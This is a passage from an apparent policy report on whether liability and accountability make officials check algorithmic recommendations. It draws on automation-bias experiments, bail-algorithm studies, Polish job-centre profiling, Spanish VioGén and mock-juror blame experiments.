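Selective adherence is hard for any liability rule to correct, because the threat of damages can make officers act on their doubts but does much less when they have none. An officer who already thinks restaurants cheat on their staff numbers will feel no doubt when the system marks a restaurant ineligible.

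*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though with staff from personnel departments and banks instead of officials. First, 528 people added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they paid back. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who had AI advice which kind of AI it came from.

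The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

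The professionals constantly overrode the AI's recommendations, but the discriminatory AI still biased their choices against women and Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An agency that looked only at overrides would have judged the oversight more favourably.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but officials probably feel the same pressure to put their employer first. If a grants agency tells its staff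 that overrides slow down the programme, that message may influence their decisions more than a distant liability rule.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

The most encouraging results on accountability come from early flight-simulator studies. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then held different students accountable for different parts of the task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid, but accountability for something else, such as steering, didn't have this effect. Holding grants officers accountable for their backlog, or for the number of files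 they close per day, is like holding the students accountable for steering, because it doesn't make the officers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

Professional pilots responded differently in a related experiment. Researchers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights and imposed accountability on some of them, which had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported afterwards that they felt accountable for how they had used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had imposed accountability on them.

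Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so the feeling need not cause the checking. The imposed accountability may also have added too little to matter, since pilots already answer to an airline, a licensing authority and their passengers, and an extra interview with a psychologist is minor by comparison. Officials have supervisors, disciplinary rules and professional pride, so changing one source of accountability could have little noticeable effect on them too.

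When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember warning signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. In a trial about a grant, an officer might similarly have a sincere memory of seeing "45 employees" in the annual accounts when the accounts listed 80, or when the officer never opened them. An electronic log made at the time would be better evidence than the officer's memory.

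In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss tested accountability with a much less reliable aid. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This is good evidence that accountability can help people cope with a bad aid, though each of the four groups had only about 13 students. Frequent errors, in up to 40% of cases, also constantly reminded the students to watch the aid, while users of the grants system that is right 98 times in 100 get almost no such reminders.

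Merely telling people that they are responsible seems to do little to improve their review of AI recommendations. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made participants check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly but, to the researchers' surprise, the reminder of responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

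Participants in that experiment were only told that they were responsible, and had no real consequence to fear from ignoring this. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of writing "the final decision is yours" in a user manual than about that of owing money to the state. Agencies often write that sentence, and it is not safe to assume that it changes anything.

Skitka's second flight experiment found the same pattern. In it, 144 students flew alone or in pairs with an aid that again gave six wrong instructions. Students who were told they could check the aid against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those who were told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A third group, who also learned about the specific errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer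 than the first group.

Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. The co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring, much as a second signatory at an agency has other files to handle. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. If the same holds in an office, a pop-up asking officers to check before approving, or a rule that two people must sign, could satisfy an auditor without catching many ineligible firms. Showing officers real examples of the system's mistakes looks like a better use of their time.

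Performance pay can make people rely more on an AI's advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 participants to estimate prices with an algorithm's advice. Some received fixed pay, some were paid according to their own performance, and others competed for rewards in a tournament. Both kinds of performance pay led participants to spend more time on the task and rely more on the algorithm.

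Older experiments found the opposite. Greiner and colleagues cite work from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives led people to put effort into their own unproductive guesses instead of using a helpful formula. The difference may come from the tasks or from how familiar people are with algorithms. The newer result is another reason not to mistake a high agreement rate for laziness.

Performance pay also differs from liability because it rewards good decisions as well as penalizing bad ones, while an official under a liability rule gains nothing for a good decision and is liable for some bad ones. The participants on fixed pay may resemble officials more, and they in particular used the advice more when the researchers described the algorithm as also incorporating human expertise. A vendor who tells an agency that experienced auditors helped design the system could have a similar effect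 on its staff.

### When accountability improves thinking

The mixed results fit a much larger literature on judgment without machines. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed that literature and found that accountability can weaken biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and choice.

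For accountability to be useful, people have to know before they make up their minds that they will answer for the decision, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. They have to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, should care about accuracy and about how the person reasoned, and should have a legitimate reason to ask.

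The reason is that people try to avoid effort. If they know the audience's view, the easiest thing is to adopt it, which psychologists call the acceptability heuristic. If they don't know it, they have to anticipate objections from several sides. Once they have committed themselves, though, they put their effort into defending what they did.

Suppose an experienced colleague picks one of the grants officer's files at random every week and asks how the officer reached the decision. If the colleague knows the rules well and has no preference for approvals or refusals, this is close to the useful kind of accountability. If the manager who bought the AI system and wants the backlog gone asks the questions instead, the officer knows what the manager wants to hear, and accountability could itself produce rubber-stamping.

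An audit court is somewhere in between. It is independent and entitled to question the officer, but it does so long after the officer signed, and the officer can guess that it objects more to lost money than to refused applications. The officer knew in advance that a court might ask, as the theory requires, but probably wasn't thinking about it on an ordinary day with sixty files to close.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which the wrong kind of accountability made people stick to failing investments, pay attention to irrelevant details, and avoid risk and ambiguity too indiscriminately. An officer who approved a firm's first instalment might approve the second to protect the first decision, even after finding the 80 employees.

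Tetlock and Mellers also ask whether accountability makes people better at telling cases apart or only changes which errors they make. They use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they need before acting. A hypothetical example illustrates the difference, using the same 1,000 files marked eligible, 20 of them wrongly.

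| Officer | Ineligible firms caught (of 20) | Eligible firms refused (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any accountability | 10 | 10 |
| More cautious, but no better at reading files | 14 | 50 |
| Better at reading files | 14 | 8 |

The cautious officer and the better reader each catch four more ineligible firms than before, but the cautious officer also turns away 40 more eligible firms, while the better reader turns away two fewer. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice would score both officers the same. This is a weakness in the evidence for accountability, because defensive decisions by frightened officials would look like an improvement. Kupfer and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at how suitable the chosen applicants were.

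### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Officials may have to answer for how they made a decision or for how it turned out. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) call these process and outcome accountability in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. A grants officer under pure process accountability has to show that they compared the application with the annual accounts. Under pure outcome accountability, the officer answers only for whether the money went to an eligible firm.

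Most researchers used to prefer process accountability. An officer can't control whether a firm forged its payroll, and people who fear blame for events outside their control may protect themselves by doing what everybody else does. Tetlock and Mellers also discuss the objection that process rules can turn into ritual. People then spend their effort on looking rigorous to their superiors, like an officer who opens documents only so that the log will show it.

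Chang and colleagues compared process and outcome accountability over a much longer period than usual. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to one kind of accountability, the other, a mixture of both, or neither. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their answers as news came in. Those under process accountability had to follow guidelines for good forecasting. Those under outcome accountability received the same guidelines but were accountable only for their results.

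Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for outcomes were also more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who answer for results can try new methods and keep the ones that work, while people who answer for following guidelines have a reason to stick to them. But process accountability made forecasters better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Combining the two kinds of accountability led to more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

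The advantage of outcome accountability probably doesn't carry over to grants. The forecasters eventually learned the answers to their questions, so they could improve by trial and error, but a grants officer rarely learns that an approved firm was ineligible. Eligibility is also much more predictable than world events, because it depends on fixed rules and a few known checks reveal most of the errors. Earlier experiments on stable tasks like this tended to favour process accountability. The better knowledge sharing under process accountability would also help an agency, since an officer who has to explain their reasoning may mention that the system keeps miscounting seasonal workers.

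Liability for negligence combines outcome and process accountability. A case requires a loss, because otherwise there is nothing to repay, but the court decides it by examining the officer's process. This is fairer to officers than pure outcome accountability, but it is less complete than the combination used in the tournament. Chang and colleagues could assess forecasters whether their forecasts turned out well or badly, whereas nobody sues an officer who approves 500 files without reading them if no loss follows. Wrong refusals also rarely reach court, so officers answer mainly for wrong approvals.

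### From the laboratory to the courtroom

None of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they are liable for ordinary negligence than when they are liable only for gross negligence. The experiments usually compare people who have to justify themselves with people who don't, which is closer to comparing some liability with none. Wilkins points out in a thesis at Arizona State University that researchers have studied accountability between people far more than accountability in work with machines.

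A duty to explain in the laboratory is also more certain than a lawsuit. A participant knows that the interview will take place, perhaps within the hour. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of pursuit, an officer who never checks anything faces one claim per 1,000 files, possibly years after signing. An officer who has signed thousands of files without hearing from a court may stop thinking about liability. The experiments could therefore easily overstate its effect on everyday attention.

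The experiments could also understate the effect of liability, because participants risk only a few awkward minutes, while an officer could lose several years' salary. A colleague's trial over a single file might frighten a whole department, which no laboratory can reproduce. It isn't clear that this fear would make officers read more carefully. They might instead refuse more firms or collect more signatures.

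The experiments also leave open whether officials check more carefully because they might owe damages or because they might have to explain themselves. In the flight simulators, people who felt accountable checked more without any threat of damages. If having to explain themselves makes officials careful, raising the threshold from ordinary to gross negligence may reduce their attention less than the economic models predict, because a court deciding whether negligence was gross still has to ask what the official opened, read and compared. But officials will face those questions only if someone brings the case, and prosecutors have less reason to do so when they need to prove gross negligence to win.

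## What judges and caseworkers did with real algorithmic recommendations

Some courts and public agencies have given their staff algorithmic recommendations for years and kept records of what the staff did with them. The most detailed studies concern bail in the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, but they risk bad publicity and, if elected, losing their jobs. Their decisions are therefore better evidence about fear of blame than about fear of owing the state money.

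### A new recommendation in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The employee had filled in a checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists its 12 questions. For example, a pending case added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Employees told judges the risk level but not the total.

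The legislature hoped to reduce the number of people in jail with a state law that took effect in June 2011. The law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without asking them for money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It contained no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give the employee a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

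Most agencies introduce predictions and recommendations together, so nobody can tell which changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced risk levels before recommendations. The risk level determined the recommendation, so the recommendation gave a judge who already knew the level no new information about the defendant. If judges used the algorithm only for information, adding the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. If following a recommendation makes a mistake less harmful to the judge, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, judges should have become more lenient, but only towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

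Judges became more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright compared the change in these defendants' cases with the change in high-risk cases over the same period (difference-in-differences), using the high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without the recommendation. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation raised this by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, but judges still followed only about 46% of the lenient recommendations.

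The other method uses only defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 came with a recommendation. Judges had already treated the two differently before the law. They had heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Albright therefore subtracted the gap before the law from the gap after it, a method called differences-in-discontinuities.

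| Cut-off | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 against 14 points (only 13 gets a recommendation) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 against 6 points (the recommendation is the same) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

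This figure may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Judges who had ignored the levels before might have become more lenient just because they were now considering a "moderate" rating.

The lower cut-off, between low and moderate risk, gives an idea of how many judges this affected. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so a change in the gap there should come only from judges who had started listening to the levels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the judges who had ignored the levels responded to them like everybody else once they heard them, judges had already been using them in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases. The remaining 20% may have inflated the result at the upper cut-off, so Albright corrects it as follows:

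effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"

The effect of the label is at most 8.1 points, because the gap before the law was 6.5 points and judges used the levels in only 80% of cases (6.5/0.8 = 8.1). The recommendation by itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, increasing lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

The 80% is a rough estimate. It assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both cut-offs, and the 2.0-point change it is based on isn't statistically significant. Albright therefore also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that these defendants were low risk, but lenient decisions in their cases still rose by about 15 points, from 66%. New information about the defendants can't easily explain this rise.

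### Cover for a risky decision

Albright interprets the result as a change in judges' personal liability, by which she means blame and its consequences for their careers. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person who was detained would have been harmless. After June 2011, a judge who released the wrong person could say that the legislature had recommended the release.

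Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. One admitted to sometimes citing a defendant's risk score to justify a decision that the victim opposed. Another found the score most useful when there had been no time to read the file before court. In hearings Esthappan observed at one of the courts, judges cited the score when it supported what they wanted to do. When it didn't, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and briefly gave their own reason. Being harsher than the score suggested did not hurt them politically.

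Hausman's study of US immigration detention is consistent with the Kentucky result. According to Albright, Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its system. However, the system's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal of the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

Albright didn't measure blame, though, and there are other possible explanations for what happened in Kentucky. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. They may also have learned something from it. "Moderate" only means riskier than "low", so a judge who didn't know how risky moderate-risk defendants were might have inferred from the recommendation that they were usually safe to release. Overriding the recommendation also took a little more effort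 because judges had to give a reason, but a reason could be two words on the phone, which can't have been much of a deterrent.

The law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes too. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences, but had less than three months of data from before the law with which to detect any other confounding changes.

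Esthappan cites an earlier study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as administrators lost interest in the tool, fell just as sharply. The recommendations gave judges the same protection from blame throughout, so the wish to avoid blame doesn't explain the decline on its own. Pressure from administrators probably mattered too.

In Kentucky, the recommendation protected judges from blame for releasing defendants, which helped produce the releases the legislature wanted. At the grants agency, a mark of "eligible" would protect officials in the same way and lead to more approvals. That would help eligible firms whose files look doubtful, but it would be harmful when the system has misread the accounts.

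### Judges facing an election

If fear of blame makes officials follow recommendations, they should follow them more when they have more to fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this by comparing bail judges who were up for re-election in competitive partisan races with colleagues who weren't. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

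The two groups of judges were otherwise very similar. According to the study's appendix, Angelova and colleagues had data on 38,953 hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. In both groups, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges overrode 23% of its recommendations over the whole period. These similarities make it hard to attribute the temporary change to more obedient judges happening to run for office.

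The additional detentions hardly changed the rate of misconduct before trial. Detaining more high-risk defendants should have reduced it, because someone in jail can't skip a court date or commit a burglary. With only 17 judges, the study may have been too small to detect a slight improvement. Still, it is the clearest evidence from real decisions that more pressure can increase agreement with an algorithm without noticeably improving the results.

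The pressure pushed judges towards the cautious recommendation, which fits the prediction that fear makes officials follow warnings more often. We can't tell from the study whether a frightened grants officer would also sign more of the files marked eligible. The judges also knew the date of the election, whereas an officer can't know when, or whether, an audit court will ask about a file.

### Whether overrides made decisions better

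A reviewer who agrees with an algorithm does harm only if the reviewer could have made a better decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined this in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. The report also contained details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges and sometimes signs of mental illness. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

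They overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, but the rate was 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

Fear of blame would seem to produce the opposite pattern, since releasing someone against a recommendation to detain is the decision most likely to end up in the newspapers. The judges may have overridden the algorithm despite this risk because they thought it recommended detention too often. The law in this city directs judges to release most defendants, and they released 83% of them. We can't tell fear from disagreement by override rates alone, so the change before an election is better evidence.

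Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of judges' overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss a court date or commit a new offence. At the same rate, the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have committed misconduct, the judge's choices led to two more cases of misconduct without releasing more people. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm, but was stricter or more lenient, would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

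The judge detained some of the algorithm's 80 people, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota. Defendants are assigned to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, which shows how such people behave when released. From the pattern across all judges, the researchers estimated what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score.

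An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This last figure is uncertain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them.

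Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because judges may have different priorities, such as caring more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to do better on racial fairness, so the others weren't simply giving up accuracy for fairness.

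The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, seemingly by making better use of information it lacked. How often they overrode it didn't explain their advantage over their colleagues. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no clear difference.

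The weaker judges also reacted more strongly right after hearing a case in which somebody on release was arrested for a serious violent offence. They became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but misconduct didn't detectably change. Grants officers might react similarly to a colleague's trial.

These findings weaken the case for using a high liability threshold to encourage overrides. If officials' overrides are mostly mistakes, protecting officials from liability will mostly protect mistakes. But a bail judge has to predict what a person will do, usually without asking them any questions, and nothing in the report can confirm the prediction. The grants officer can check in the annual accounts that the firm has 80 employees. An override based on that figure is much more likely to be right than one based on a judge's impression of a stranger. If the officer has only a feeling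 that restaurants cheat, the bail results are a good reason to follow the system.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Officials in European administrative systems agree with algorithmic recommendations much more often, although the evidence is thinner. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), people in the second profile could apply for the widest range of programmes, such as training and subsidised jobs, but faced penalties if they didn't cooperate. Those in the third had no duty to look for work and had access to only some of the programmes. According to a 2018 article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed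 were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

Caseworkers were supposed to treat the profile as advice, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases. Automation bias may be part of the reason. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the same caseworkers, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on such mental limits. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also shaped how staff oversaw the algorithm. Policy is particularly relevant here. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain that about 90% of the unemployed had previously belonged to some priority group, which left local staff free to choose whom to help. The ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over those choices. HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's profile, so near-total agreement was roughly what the ministry's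 policy called for.

The 99.4% may also overstate how closely caseworkers followed the system. Many treated the computer as the decision-maker, but HIIG reports that others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A caseworker who does this by choosing suitable answers to the system's questions gets the desired profile without having to override anything. Esthappan cites research that found court staff elsewhere doing much the same with risk assessments. At the grants agency, an officer could correct a wrong staff number before running the system, or enter a false one, and in both cases the log would record perfect agreement.

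A rule on repaying losses would probably also have failed to make the Polish caseworkers more careful. Someone wrongly placed in the third profile might lose the chance of a training course, but the job centre's accounts would show no loss, so the caseworker would have nothing to repay. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed could not appeal against their profile. Without appeals, a caseworker who accepted a wrong profile was unlikely to hear about it again.

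In Spain, police officers use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers can raise the system's risk level but can't lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. Some of this agreement is compulsory, since an officer who thinks the level is too high has to accept it anyway. Raising the level gives the woman more protection but makes more work for the police. Keeping it avoids that work and lets the officer cite the system's estimate if she is attacked, so officers may have an incentive to leave the level unchanged in the cases where raising it could save a life.

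| System | Recommendations that staff followed | Who could override them |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky after June 2011 | About 46% of lenient recommendations | The judge, with a brief reason |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | 82% (88% of "release", 46% of "detain") | The judge, for any reason |
| Polish job centres | 99.4% | The caseworker, though the rules made it difficult |
| Spanish police | About 95% | The officer, but only upwards |

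American judges are used to independence and work under a law that gives them discretion, while a European caseworker has a manager and a ministry that wants uniform decisions. The systems also give different kinds of advice. The table therefore can't show that European officials are more obedient than American judges. None of the figures compares officials who would have to pay for ordinary negligence with officials who would have to pay only for gross negligence.

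An agreement rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. The Polish caseworkers changed 0.6% of profiles. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the caseworkers corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. If only 0.6% were wrong, they could have corrected them all. Someone would have had to recheck a sample of profiles independently to find out which is closer to the truth.

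There is good evidence that the Polish algorithm contained errors, but an individual caseworker could hardly have found them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to apply and traced much of the difference between them to decisions by the ministry and the employment service. A caseworker could have asked every question carefully and entered every answer correctly, and the computer might still have assigned a profile that didn't follow from the law.

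## How mock jurors and the public blame people who follow or reject AI advice

Bail judges in Kentucky acted as if a recommendation protected them from blame, but it protects them only if other people accept it as an excuse. Researchers have tested whether people do by telling members of the public about a decision that ended badly, varying whether the decision-maker followed an AI's advice, and asking how much the decision-maker was at fault.

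### The judge and the drunk driver

The experiment closest to an official's situation is by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Nearly 2,800 people from two representative US samples read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then caused another drunken crash and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was for either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected.

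On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following or rejecting the algorithm's advice than for deciding alone. The researchers had expected less blame for following it and more for rejecting it. Blame rose by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and by 6% when the judge rejected it, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge.

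In a second study with 1,423 people, both increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant. In the first study, the advice did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. So following an algorithm doesn't seem to protect a judge from public blame, and rejecting its advice seems to do little harm to the judge's public standing.

The second study also asked whether the judge should have relied more on their own judgment. Respondents were more likely to think so when the judge had agreed with the algorithm, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues calculate that this belief explains about 66% of agreement's effect on blame, but the whole effect in this study was less than 3% of the scale, and they warn that the calculation isn't very robust.

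Blame varied with respondents' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than people with the least. When the judge followed it, they assigned about 17% less, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most respondents didn't trust experts enough to punish the judge for ignoring one. An official who answers to people with more faith in technical advice might be treated differently.

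Evidence from other countries is mixed, and it concerns public bodies rather than individual officials. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when an AI had made the decision or assisted with it. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. The childcare benefits scandal may have made Dutch respondents less forgiving, but the studies also asked about different kinds of error.

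Advice from a person may be a slightly better excuse than advice from an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people who followed human advice slightly less responsible than people who followed AI advice, but did not punish them any less.

### Doctors who rejected the AI's advice

Studies of medical malpractice find a clearer advantage in following AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and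 in every version the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. The physicians are especially relevant because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable, which implies a lower risk of liability.

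| Who judged | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Non-standard dose, following the AI | Non-standard dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first row, following the AI raises the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gives (5.77 − 4.55, or 5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose raises it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI recommended that dose. A doctor who accepts a standard recommendation therefore gets both increases, and one who rejects it gets neither. If the AI recommends the unusual dose, the doctor can get only one of the increases, so the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice are fairly close (5.09 and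 4.55). Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both".

The pattern held in 2023, but the advantage of following the AI had shrunk by about two-thirds, to 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues treat the result as a replication, though only the pattern was replicated. Estimates of how strongly liability pushes doctors towards AI should use the smaller figure, or at least not rely on the larger one alone.

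The German physicians were more lenient overall than the American public. They rated a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation significantly lower than one who accepted it, and they did not consider an unusual dose less reasonable if the AI had recommended it. German adults gave a doctor almost no credit for following an AI recommendation to use an unusual dose. Only 248 physicians took part, all from four university hospitals, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

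For a grants officer, standard care would be whatever the programme's rules and the agency's checklist require. An officer who follows the AI and approves the firm with 80 employees has broken the size limit, and is in roughly the same position as the doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice. But the doctor knew that the dose was unusual, whereas an officer who never opened the file didn't know that the recommendation broke a rule. These experiments did not measure what people think of someone who accepts advice without finding out what it implies.

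### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

A radiologist who misses a bleed on a scan is in some ways closer to the grants officer, because both could have seen the evidence. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University presented such cases to mock jurors in a study in NEJM AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient by deciding that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

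| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors were not significantly more lenient toward a radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI than toward one who had no AI. They were harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI, and in the brain bleed case this disagreement raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points.

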